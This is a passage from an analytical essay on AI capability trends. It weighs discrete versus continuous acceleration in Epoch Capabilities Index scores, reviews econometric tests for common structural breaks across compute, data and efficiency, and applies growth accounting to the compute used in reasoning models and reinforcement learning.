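Evidence from ordinary work also suggests a narrower acceleration. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of tasks AI completed with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The comparison covers only a few months at one company, but it includes the messy tasks that benchmarks tend to leave out.

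### The case for discrete regimes

On the discrete view, progress is steady while developers rely on one way of improving models and changes pace when they find another, as they did with reasoning training. In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI described the reasoning frontier as advancing linearly.

The strongest evidence for this view is that the two trends existed side by side. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the trend line for non-reasoning models was at 135.6 and the one for reasoning models was at 143.8. A single smooth curve over time gives only one value for any date, so it can't explain an eight-point gap between two types of model available at the same time.

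However, the gap is less decisive than it looks, because developers may have moved their best people and most of their spare compute to reasoning models by then. If so, the non-reasoning line understates how fast those models would have improved with developers' full effort. The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes made within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computation while answering.

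The timing also fits the discrete view poorly. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* fitted a kinked line to METR's record-setting models and found that it scored better than a straight line on BIC. The faster trend seemed to begin in early 2024, months before o1-preview, and it included several models without reasoning training. Refitting on resampled data put half of the kink dates between late February and early May 2024, although the earliest 5% fell at or before the start of 2023. The author still came to favor reasoning as the explanation after fitting separate lines to models with and without reasoning training. As with the ECI, a jump in September 2024 could have made the kink look earlier.

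### The case for continuous acceleration

On the continuous view, reasoning training was one in a long series of improvements, and the trend was already steepening. The gains from each method may come in a burst and then fade, but if enough methods overlap, the frontier advances smoothly. Continuous progress can still be fast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contrasts the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects dramatic but continuous acceleration, with people who expect bottlenecks to limit it. One proposed cause of the acceleration is that AI increasingly helps with AI research.

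An AI that could do anything a human can would be able to complete tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. A horizon that doubles at a fixed rate never becomes infinite, so the doublings must eventually come faster, which is known as superexponential growth. If each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 12.5 times the time the first one takes.

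METR (2026) calls this a good argument but warns that there is little data on how superexponential growth will be. Forecasts depend heavily on this. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* took the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and varied the parameter that sets how much easier each doubling gets. The forecast date for superintelligence was July 2034 with a value of 0.92, and after 2045 with a value of 1, which means ordinary exponential growth.

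The data so far provide limited support for superexponential growth. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds that such growth is not yet well supported on METR's measure, which requires the same success rate at every task length. It finds stronger support on the measure it proposes, which compares AI with how reliably humans complete tasks of each length. But METR has played down those human success rates because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks.

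*From AGI to ASI* notes that hyperbolic growth usually slows long before it becomes infinite, which produces an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI constrained its smooth candidates to be straight or to steepen, so none of them could show a slowdown. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data in February and found that growth had already passed its fastest point. They also proposed a model with separate S-curves for basic and reasoning ability, which is close to the discrete view but predicts a slowdown once the reasoning curve flattens. The ECI shows no such slowdown. Its record rose from 156.2 in early February to 173.4 in November, a faster rate than in the year before.

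### How much more data would settle it

An artificial example shows why the dispute is hard to resolve. Suppose the true trend rises 8 points a year for two years, then 15 points a year for the next two. A new record appears every two months and is typically 1.5 points off the trend, about as far as the ECI records since 2024 are from Epoch AI's kinked line. The best-fitting quadratic stays within 1.3 points of the true trend throughout, which is less than the typical error in a single score.

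The table starts with two years of data before the kink and shows how the evidence builds up after it. The odds are approximate. They leave out random variation in the individual scores and include a penalty for the kink's one extra parameter, as in AIC.

| Data after the kink | Typical odds for the kink over a quadratic |
|---|---|
| 1 year | About 1 to 1 |
| 2 years | 1.4 to 1 |
| 3 years | About 15 to 1 |
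| 4 years | More than 1,000 to 1 |

An analyst with two years of data after the kink would therefore need about 12 more months of data for fairly strong evidence. A smaller change would take longer to detect. If the slope rose by 3.5 points a year instead of 7, four years of data would give odds of about 3 to 1.

Three years of data after a kink in April 2024 would run to spring 2027. That date is optimistic for the ECI, which has few records from before the kink, and it assumes that the new trend lasts until then. If the pace changes again before then, two kinks will be even harder to tell from a smooth curve than one.

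### What each view predicts next

The discrete view predicts that the ECI will keep its present slope until developers adopt another new method. The continuous view predicts that the slope itself will keep rising. Extending the three curves fitted to the December 2025 scores turns these into numbers:

| Date | Straight line | Kink | Quadratic | Actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | 156.9 | 162.9 | 163.4 | 162.5 |
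| 12 November 2026 | 161.5 | 169.5 | 171.2 | 173.4 |
| 12 November 2027 | 172.4 | 185.0 | 191.4 | |

By June 2026 the straight line was more than five points too low, which is good evidence that the acceleration was real. The kink and the quadratic were both within a point of the record and within half a point of each other. The November score comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, in which the blogger Zvi reported 173.4 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 169.8 for the runner-up, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

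Fable 5.2 is closer to the quadratic, but one model isn't enough to decide the matter. Epoch AI's September forecast assumed a constant slope for reasoning models and gave a central value of 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2's score was high but within that range, even before allowing for later refits of the index. Todd suggested, when discussing an earlier outlier, that a single strong result might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that a developer can't sustain.

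Whether progress looks like a break or steady acceleration can also depend on which models are included. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including its internal models makes a rising pace more plausible.

Some forecasters who expect AI-driven acceleration have made predictions that we can soon test. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that, if nobody deliberately slows development, a company will probably have an AI researcher in 2027 that it would rather keep than the best human team working without AI. On the discrete view, such an advance would need another change of method, and we can't predict from the present trend when that change will come.

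Capability scores may become less useful for telling a break from steady acceleration just as the two forecasts diverge. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. In the artificial example, if the typical error in a score doubled from 1.5 points to 3, the odds after four years would fall from more than 1,000 to 1 to about 3 to 1.

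## Testing whether several series broke together

The simplest way to look for a joint shift is to estimate the date of each input's break separately and check whether the confidence intervals for those dates overlap. But wide intervals overlap easily, so this method is most likely to indicate a joint shift when the data are worst. Economists have developed tests that fit all the series at once and measure how much worse the fit gets when every series has to break on the same date.

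No published study appears to have applied such a test to the inputs of AI progress. The nearest work is on capability. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well 20 AI models design experiments and interpret the results. One measure, how much less compute a model needs than a human expert to reach the same score, doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. The quality of the models' final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Jaffe and Sherburn examined each series separately, but both measures come from the same runs and share their errors, so only a joint test could show how different the two trends are. Ge and colleagues estimated separate turning dates for two parts of capability, basic ability and reasoning ability.

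### Comparing one date with several

If the analyst replaces each value on a logarithmic scale with its change since the previous quarter, a straight line becomes flat and a kink becomes a shift from one average to another. Compute that doubles twice a year gains half a doubling a quarter. If it starts to double three times a year, the average rises to three quarters of a doubling. For series i in quarter t,

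growth = g_i + d_i·[t ≥ τ_i] + e_it

where g_i is the old growth rate, d_i the change, τ_i the date of the break and e_it the error. Each series keeps its own growth rate and its own change, and the test concerns only the dates.

The analyst fits the equations together, because their errors may be related. A quarter with several unusually large models can push up both compute and data, for example. The analyst fits the system once with a single date for all the series and once with a separate date for each, then calculates the likelihood ratio:

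LR = T·(ln|Σ_common| − ln|Σ_separate|)

T is the number of quarters, and |Σ| is the determinant of Σ, the table of error variances and covariances. If the errors are uncorrelated, |Σ| is the product of the variances. In that case, if requiring a common date raises the error variances of three 40-quarter series by 2%, 3% and 5%, LR is 40 × (ln 1.02 + ln 1.03 + ln 1.05), or about 3.9.

Earlier methods assumed that the series shared their break dates. Oka and Perron (2017) knew of no existing test of that assumption and developed one in *Testing for Common Breaks in a Multiple Equations System*. For shifts in average growth, no standard table gives the cut-off for the test's likelihood-ratio (LR) statistic, so the analyst has to simulate it for each application.

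The cut-off is easier to find when kinks are fitted directly to the levels. Kim, Oka and colleagues (2018) showed in *Inference Related to Common Breaks in a Multivariate System* that LR then follows the familiar chi-square distribution in large samples, provided that errors in one period don't carry over into the next. Requiring three series to share a date removes two free dates, so the 5% cut-off is 5.99. If the 3.9 in the example came from kinked lines, it would be too small to reject a common date.

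Fitting levels also suits AI data better than fitting growth rates. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year, which is 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and each estimate has a 90% interval of a factor of three in either direction. A growth rate calculated from two models released three months apart then has a typical error of 1.6 orders of magnitude a year, more than twice the growth itself. Growth rates work better when shocks are permanent, so that each one shifts all later values.

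### What a common-date test can miss

Kim and colleagues applied their test to temperatures and radiative forcing, the energy imbalance that greenhouse gases and other factors impose on the climate. They asked whether the two changed slope together in the early 1960s, when warming sped up, and again in the early 1990s, when it slowed. Two trending series can be correlated by accident, but this is less likely if they also change slope together.

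For the earlier change, Kim and colleagues found that the break in forcing stayed at 1963 or 1966 whichever temperature series they paired it with, while the breaks in temperature were widely scattered. With cut-offs set by simulation, the test still didn't reject a common date, because the temperature series were so noisy that almost any date fitted them about equally well. When the researchers removed the effects of two natural climate oscillations, most of the temperature breaks moved to around 1960. The test again didn't reject a common date, but there was now much better reason to believe that the breaks shared one.

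A noisy efficiency series could pass a test for a common break date with compute even if efficiency had changed pace years earlier. An analyst of AI inputs should therefore report each series' separately estimated break date and its interval alongside the joint test.

Standard cut-offs can cause the opposite mistake, rejecting a common break date when the series did break together. In Kim and colleagues' simulations with 100 observations, the likelihood-ratio test should have rejected a true common date 5% of the time, but rejected it up to 50% of the time when errors persisted from one period to the next. Cut-offs from a bootstrap that reproduced this persistence kept the rate near 5%.

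The joint approach can also help determine whether a noisy series broke at all. Kim and colleagues took the break in forcing as given and tested whether adding one to temperature improved the fit of the whole system. Tests on temperature alone had given mixed results for the slowdown of the 1990s. With only 52 years of data, the joint test found a break at the 10% level in seven or eight of eleven filtered temperature series, depending on the measure of forcing. A similar test could use training compute, which outsiders measure relatively well, to look for a break in training data. The method gains power from errors the two series share, so those errors must come from real common shocks rather than from how someone built the series.

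### What the main methods assume

In *Testing For and Dating Common Breaks in Multivariate Time Series*, Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock (1998) assumed that all the series broke once, at the same date, and derived a confidence interval for that date. They applied the method to average growth in the output of three European countries, and in US consumption, investment and output. Adding series that share the break narrows the interval, but a longer history doesn't, because only the observations close to a shift in average growth help to date it.

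The analyst also has to decide what may change at the break. In Estima's *Bai Lumsdaine Stock REStud 1998*, which replicates the European results, only the intercept changes. Estima says that letting every coefficient change probably allows too much freedom. (Estima also found that a programming error had put the published break date off by one period.) Casini and Perron note that holding some coefficients fixed can make estimates more precise and tests more powerful. Because the AI series are so short, there is a strong case for letting only the growth rates change.

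A single shared break is too restrictive for some questions about AI, such as whether compute and data changed pace together while efficiency stayed on trend. *Estimating and Testing Structural Changes in Multivariate Regressions* (Qu and Perron, 2007) allows several breaks, each affecting all the equations or only some, and also lets the size of the errors change. This matters for training compute because estimates have become less certain as developers disclose less, and a method that assumes constant noise could falsely detect a new trend when only the scatter has widened.

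#### Co-breaking

Several series co-break if each has a break but some weighted sum of them does not. The idea is associated with the econometrician David Hendry. A growing overestimate of compute produces co-breaking, since it makes compute growth appear to speed up and efficiency growth appear to slow while effective compute stays on trend. A real slowdown in algorithmic progress that happened to offset faster compute growth would look the same.

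Oka and Perron point out that co-breaking is distinct from having a common break date. If compute accelerates in 2020 and efficiency in 2022, and capability accelerates in proportion each time, the three series co-break without sharing a break date. A co-breaking test can therefore show that inputs explain a change in capability when a common-date test would find no joint shift.

The weights have to come from theory or earlier data, because when two series share one break, some combination of them always cancels it. If one speeds up by two units and the other by one, subtracting twice the second from the first removes the break. Log compute and log efficiency get equal weights because effective compute is the product of compute and efficiency. For capability, the weight is the number of index points that each tenfold increase in effective compute added before the break. If subtracting this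 weight times the base-10 log of effective compute from capability leaves no break, the old relationship still holds, provided the analyst measured efficiency without using the same capability scores.

#### Markov-switching models

James Hamilton's 1989 Markov-switching model treats the growth rate as dependent on a hidden state. Hamilton used it for the US economy, which alternates between expansion and recession. Each period, the economy has a fixed probability of staying in its current state and otherwise switches. The model gives the probability that the economy was in each state in each period, rather than a single break date.

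A joint model for AI would give compute, data and efficiency one shared state, either fast or slow. The alternative would give each input its own state, allowing eight combinations. If the shared-state model fitted about as well as the alternative, that would favor a joint shift.

A Markov-switching model assumes that states recur, so that a second slow period would resemble the first, and analysts have to estimate the chance of switching from past switches. With one switch in twelve years and a constant switching rate, the 90% interval for the average length of a regime runs from about 2.5 years to more than 230. An analyst can make the new state permanent, but the model then describes an ordinary one-time break. Markov switching is more promising for quantities that rise and fall repeatedly, such as chip sales, than for a single change in how developers train models.

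### How much a shared date improves precision

If several series really do share a break, combining them can date it much more precisely. For n series with equally large shifts in average growth, equally noisy errors and a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two, the width of the interval relative to that from one series is

(1 + (n − 1)·ρ) / n

With three series and independent errors, the interval shrinks to a third. If one series dates the break to within 18 months, three date it to within 6. With error correlations of 0.5, the interval shrinks only to two thirds, or 12 months. For kinks fitted to the levels, the relative width is the square root of this formula, so the gain is smaller:

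| Correlation between errors | Width with three series, shift in average growth | Width with three series, kink fitted to levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 97% |

Series are seldom equally informative. Suppose two of the three each carry a tenth as much information about the break date as the best one, and all errors are independent. For a shift in average growth, the interval for the common date is then still 83% as wide as the interval from the best series alone, and the common date depends mostly on that series. In Kim and colleagues' paired tests, the common date with unfiltered temperatures always matched the date of the break in forcing.

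For AI, the number of independent series may also be smaller than it looks. A residual efficiency series adds no information to a test that already includes compute and capability. Likewise, compute adds no information to a test that already includes model size and training tokens if the analyst calculated compute from those two.

Pooling many series would help more. *Common breaks in means and in variances for panel data* (2010) studies large collections of series hit by a common shock, such as an oil price shock that affects every country's output. *Break Risk* (2020) pools a large cross-section of stocks and detects breaks in the predictability of their returns with little delay. AI has only three main inputs, but an analyst could split each one by developer or field. However, compute series from ten developers would provide much less evidence than ten independent series if all the estimates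 relied on the same assumption about chip utilisation.

All these gains depend on the series having broken at the same time. If an analyst forces one date on series that broke two years apart, the method can still produce a narrow interval around a date when neither series changed.

### How often unrelated breaks coincide

Suppose compute, data and efficiency each broke once in the same eight years, for unrelated reasons and at random times. The chance that all three breaks fall within a window covering a fraction r of the period is

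3r² − 2r³

Epoch AI's interval for the ECI break was 17 months wide. Three intervals of that width all overlap if their midpoints lie within 17 months of each other. With r = 17/96, the chance of this is about 8%, so it would be fairly surprising for all three inputs to break this close together by accident.

But a joint shift requires only two inputs to break together, and coincidences between two are common:

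| Breaks no further apart than | All three inputs | Two inputs chosen in advance | Any two of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1% | 12% | 33% |
| 12 months | 4% | 23% | 58% |
| 17 months | 8% | 32% | 73% |

If a common cause always produced breaks within 17 months of each other, finding breaks that close in all three inputs would favor a common cause over chance by about 12 to 1. The ratio would be 3 to 1 for two inputs chosen in advance and only 1.4 to 1 for any two of the three, which is almost no evidence. An analyst with intervals this wide should choose the pair before looking at the dates, or require all three inputs to break together.

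These figures may be too low, because estimated dates don't spread evenly over the whole period. Break searches commonly exclude the first and last 15% of the sample. That leaves 67 of the 96 months, and the chance that three unrelated breaks fall within 17 months of each other rises to 16%. Accidental matches are also more likely when series have several breaks. If each input broke twice in eight years, there would be eight ways to pick one break from each, and an average of 0.66 accidental triple matches instead of 0.08.

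Matching a break to a famous event is also risky, because AI has notable releases almost every month. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) checked for this by testing each month of 2022 as a possible date for a joint break in exposure to AI innovation and the public response to it. Four months contained milestones, including the release of ChatGPT, and the other eight served as placebos. The best break date was February, a placebo month, and the month of ChatGPT's release ranked eleventh out of twelve. Anyone who links a joint shift to a model release could run the same check by scoring every other month the same way and counting how many score at least as well.

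### Allowing for lags

Inputs that respond to the same cause may break at different times. If training starts six months after chips are delivered and takes three months, and testing takes another three, a surge in chip deliveries appears a year later in a training-compute series dated by model release. Token counts don't lag training compute if both series cover the same models and use the same release dates. The lag can be longer for algorithms, because developers may take years to use a published method at full scale.

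Similar delays occur in finance. Bekaert, Harvey and Lumsdaine, in *Dating the Integration of World Equity Markets*, searched for a common break in several financial series from developing markets that had opened to foreign investors. The estimated breaks usually came after the official reforms, because changing the rules has little effect until foreign money arrives.

Kim and colleagues' test can account for a known lag by checking whether two breaks are separated by that lag instead of simultaneous. If the lag is unknown, Qu and Perron's "locally ordered" breaks allow related changes to occur at different times in different equations.

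This flexibility makes coincidences more likely. If two unrelated breaks fall at random in eight years, the chance that the second series breaks between 9 and 15 months after the first is about 5%, but the chance that it does so within two years after the first is 22%. A lag predicted in advance is therefore much better evidence than one chosen to fit the data, and it could be predicted from developers' construction schedules and training times. Dating compute by the start of training instead of by release would remove part of the lag, but few developers publish that date.

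### Uneven and short series

Common-break tests usually need one value per series at regular intervals, but a quarter may have five notable AI model releases or none. Linear interpolation fills the gaps but adds no information. If two records are eleven months apart, it produces eleven identical monthly growth rates, which a test would count as eleven observations. It also forces any change in the growth rate to fall on a model's release date.

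A better approach is to fit a kinked line to each series at the models' actual release dates, with only the break date shared across series. The series can then cover different models and have different numbers of points. The bootstrap should resample whole models, which keeps each model's compute and token count together and preserves any correlation between their errors.

No method can make up for having too few models. For a kink in the middle of a series of n evenly spaced observations with independent errors, the general result in Kim and colleagues reduces to a simple formula for the standard error of the date, in years:

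4s / (d·√n)

Here s is the typical distance of a point from the trend and d is the change in the trend's annual slope. Suppose compute growth rises from 4-fold to 6-fold a year, so that d is 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, and s is 0.3 orders of magnitude. With 40 models, the 90% interval for the date of the break is about three and a half years wide. Three such series with independent errors and a common break would narrow it to two years. Narrowing it to one year would require about four times as many models in every series.

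Annual data are even less informative. Eight years of three inputs provide 24 numbers, but fitting a separate kinked line to each input takes 12 parameters, and the variances and covariances of the errors add 6 more. An analyst with so little data could report a date range for each input's break but shouldn't attach a p-value to the claim that the dates match.

### The case of 2010 to 2012

The rise of deep learning is the best-known candidate for a joint shift in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency, although the evidence is good for only one of the three. Training compute began to grow much faster, the ImageNet collection gave researchers far more labeled images, and AlexNet showed in 2012 how well a large neural network could use both.

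Compute clearly changed pace, and the lines Epoch AI fitted to the data before and after 2010 show roughly where the two trends meet. The line up to 2010 ends at about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and the line after it starts at about 10^15, 0.7 orders of magnitude higher. The later line is also steeper, by almost half an order of magnitude a year. Extended backwards, it meets the earlier line in about mid-2008, or in mid-2009 if the unusually large models are excluded.

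These dates are rough because the published values are rounded and only 19 models from before 2010 determine the earlier line. If those models were spread evenly over the period and typically lay one order of magnitude from the trend, the line's value at the end of the period would have a standard error of nearly half an order of magnitude. That alone would make the 90% interval for the crossing date more than three years wide.

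AlexNet's victory in September 2012 doesn't mark when the break in compute happened. By 2010 one group had built networks with up to nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight.

ImageNet, first published in 2009, looks more like a jump in data than a change in growth. The version used in the annual contest had about 1.2 million training images, compared with 60,000 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that had been a standard test since 1998. Researchers then used the same contest images for years, so this benchmark's training set stopped growing just as compute began to grow faster. In a series of growth rates, a jump like this appears as one extreme value rather than a lasting shift in the average, so a test for a common change in growth would be unsuitable. Two datasets are also too few to show a trend. Finding out whether data growth sped up across the field would require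 training-set sizes for many systems on both sides of 2010, in units that allow images, speech and text to be compared.

Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest of the three to test, because the standard series for image recognition starts with AlexNet in 2012. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* tracked the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1%, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among five guesses. That compute fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. The method measures how much compute it takes to reproduce a capability, so the series can't start until some system has shown that capability. Without earlier points, it can't reveal a break in 2012.

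*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a later estimate that the compute needed for image classification halves every nine months. At that rate, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the earlier study. If the two series were joined, progress would appear to accelerate where they met, even though the difference could come entirely from the methods.

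Fast progress after 2012 doesn't imply slow progress before it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* also reports that software for mixed-integer programming, a type of optimization problem, became twice as fast every 13 months for 21 years with the hardware held fixed. Image-recognition methods could have been improving at a similar pace for years before anyone measured them, or their progress could have sped up sharply when researchers adopted deep networks.

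The closeness of the dates can't make up for this missing evidence. Only one of the three events is a break in a series. The others are the publication of a dataset and the success of a model, and historians of the field group all three together partly because they happened close together. Three unrelated breaks falling at random in the 70 years that Epoch AI's compute data cover would all lie within four years of each other only about 1% of the time, but that figure applies only to breaks found independently.

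Researchers could extend the efficiency series further back by choosing an easier target, such as an accuracy on handwritten digits that systems had reached by the late 1990s, and measuring how much compute each later method needed to match it. Retraining the old and new methods on the same images would hold the data fixed and avoid relying on old compute records. If efficiency gains on that task also sped up around 2010, that would be direct evidence of a joint shift with compute, at least for image recognition. If efficiency had improved at a constant rate since the 1990s, the case for a joint shift would depend on the data series alone.

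## Which inputs changed when reasoning models appeared in 2024

Capability grew faster in 2024, but training compute stayed close to its old trend. For the rise of deep learning, by contrast, the best evidence is a break in training compute, and no capability index goes back far enough to compare with it. To find out which inputs changed in 2024, an analyst can start from the faster growth in capability and work backwards.

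### Accounting for a change in growth

Economists use growth accounting to work out how much each input contributed to a country's growth. For AI, the sum is

g = w_C·c + w_D·d + w_A·a

Here g is the growth of a capability index in points a year, and c, d and a are the growth of compute, data and algorithmic efficiency in orders of magnitude a year. Each weight w is the number of points the index gains when its input grows tenfold. Training compute already reflects the number of tokens, so d should cover only what more or better data add at fixed compute.

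When g changes, the analyst can split the change in two:

change in g = Σ w_old·(x_new − x_old) + Σ (w_new − w_old)·x_new

where x stands for the growth of each input in turn. The part with w_old is what faster inputs would have added if their effects had stayed the same. The rest comes from changes in how much each input matters.

Suppose compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year throughout, while efficiency growth rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and data growth from 0.4 to 1.0. Compute and efficiency each have a weight of 6, and data has a weight of 5. The index should then gain 8 points a year before the break and 12.2 after it. If it gains 15 after the break instead, faster input growth explains 4.2 of the 7 extra points and changed weights explain 2.8.

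Now suppose the weight on data could be anywhere from 2 to 8. The weights still have to add up to 8 points a year before the break, so a higher weight on data means a lower one on compute and efficiency:

| Weight on data | Weight on compute and efficiency | Extra points from data | Extra points from efficiency | Extra points from changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
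| 5 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

With identical growth figures, the break can look mostly like a change in weights or mostly like a surge in data.

The result also depends on the order of the calculation. If the 2.8 points in the middle row come entirely from a higher weight on data, the faster data growth contributes 4.7 points at the new weight, compared with 3.0 at the old one. The extra 1.7 points are a joint effect, which neither change would have produced alone. Weights can also depend on the inputs. In the historical reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, innovations whose benefit grows with compute account for 88% of the efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale.

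### Pretraining compute

Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of compute from families of Llama models. Their central estimate converts to about 9.2 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute. After the 2024 break, the ECI rose 7.1 points a year faster than before. Training compute alone could explain that only if its growth had jumped from fivefold to about thirtyfold a year. With the highest and lowest Llama estimates, the required growth is 22-fold and 60-fold a year, respectively.

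Growth in training compute explains less than half of the capability gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10^25. At 9.2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) per tenfold increase in training compute, this threefold rise accounts for 4.6 of the 24.2 points between the two models. The top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, 2 × 10^26 FLOP, would account for about 9.

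Figures for single training runs leave out the compute developers use for experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs used a minority of research compute at all three companies it compared. A surge in experiments could therefore have produced better methods without showing up in the training-compute series. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. The three year-end figures behind this estimate can't show the earlier trend, but they show no sudden surge when reasoning models arrived.

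### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

To train a reasoning model, a developer typically has a pretrained model write several answers to a question, marks them with a program, and adjusts the model to make the successful answers more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this in detail. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which skipped training on human-written examples of reasoning, the lab drew 16 answers to each question and scored each answer as

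(r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16. Counting only correctness, if four answers are right, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The method therefore depends on how good the pretrained model already is. If the model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each try, 16 tries will include a right answer only 1.6% of the time. At 1% per try the figure is 15%, and at 10% it is 81%. Steady progress in pretraining could make reinforcement learning effective quite abruptly.

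The first reasoning models needed little extra compute. DeepSeek reports 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero and 147,000 for the whole R1 project, which cost about $294,000. Pretraining the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, took 2.664 million hours on the same type of chip. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* had estimated that R1's reinforcement learning took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 20% of pretraining compute. To do that much in 147,000 hours, the chips would have had to run more than three times as fast as they did in pretraining, so the estimate was probably too high.

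| Model | Reinforcement learning | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | Under 10^20 FLOP | Under 0.01% |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 chip-hours, about 10^23 FLOP | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 chip-hours | About 4%, by chip-hours |
| xAI's Grok 4 | Undisclosed | 10% to 100% |

The Microsoft and Nvidia figures are low partly because both models first learned from the outputs of other reasoning models, whose compute is not included. For Grok 4, the upper figure comes from a chart xAI showed at the model's launch, and the lower one from Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's o3. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million in total, though it warns that xAI's statements were vague. If cost is proportional to compute, reinforcement learning accounted for between $45 million and $245 million of that.

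The compute used for reinforcement learning grew extremely fast. OpenAI used ten times as much for o3 as for o1, which it had released four months earlier. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, writes that xAI also reported a tenfold increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. A separate series for reinforcement-learning compute would therefore show a sharp break, but total training compute hardly changed at first. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, illustrates this by supposing that o1's total was 1.01 times its pretraining compute and o3's was 1.1 times.

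At 9.2 points per tenfold increase, that extra compute should have added about a third of an ECI point, but o3 is 4.5 points above o1 in Epoch AI's December 2025 scores. Some of the difference may come from a better pretrained model, but a unit of reinforcement-learning compute seems to have added far more capability than a unit of pretraining compute. In growth accounting, this is a change in the weight given to an input. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on the reinforcement-learning stage was enough for huge gains.

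#### How the returns change with scale

This weight doesn't stay constant. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on training experiments and fitted the results with

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. If a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and B is 1, raising compute from a tenth of C_mid to C_mid adds 16 percentage points. The next tenfold increase adds another 16, and the one after that adds 3.

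For the best training recipe, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the performance ceiling from 52% to 61%, so this one algorithmic change increased what all later compute could achieve.

Returns measured on one kind of task may not apply to another. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a power law to results in mathematics, using models of up to 72 billion parameters. But *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that no single log-linear law described the best use of compute throughout training in Craftax, a survival game. The paper argues against expecting scaling laws for arbitrary reinforcement-learning environments.

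### Checkable tasks as a new kind of data

DeepSeek trained R1 on about 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, all with answers that a program could check. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. The questions are short, averaging 122 tokens in mathematics, 161 in science and about 420 in logic. The mathematics, science and logic questions total about 13 million tokens, less than a millionth of the 14.8 trillion used in pretraining, so they would barely change an ordinary token count.

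R1-Zero also learned from its own answers. Its training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million in total. Generating this much training text from a small set of questions took compute, so data and compute were not independent inputs.

R1's results suggest that these questions mattered. DeepSeek-V3 scored 39% on the AIME mathematics competition and R1 scored 80%, but on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the score rose only from 42% to 49%. DeepSeek attributed the weaker engineering results to having very little relevant reinforcement-learning data. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) credits hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute, rather than large-scale human annotation.

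Gains also reached some tasks that are hard to check. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts and found that only about 10% of benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models did well on a test of creative, open-ended answers, but showed little gain on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can identify where a photo was taken.

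A break in the supply of checkable tasks is plausible, but no public series counts them by date. DeepSeek's figures cover only one project, after the acceleration had begun. Even a count of tasks would not be enough, because a model learns nothing from tasks it always or never solves.

### Intermediate steps and compute per answer

Researchers had shown by 2022 that language models did better on some problems when a prompt told them to work step by step. The change in 2024 was that developers trained models to make good use of much longer reasoning.

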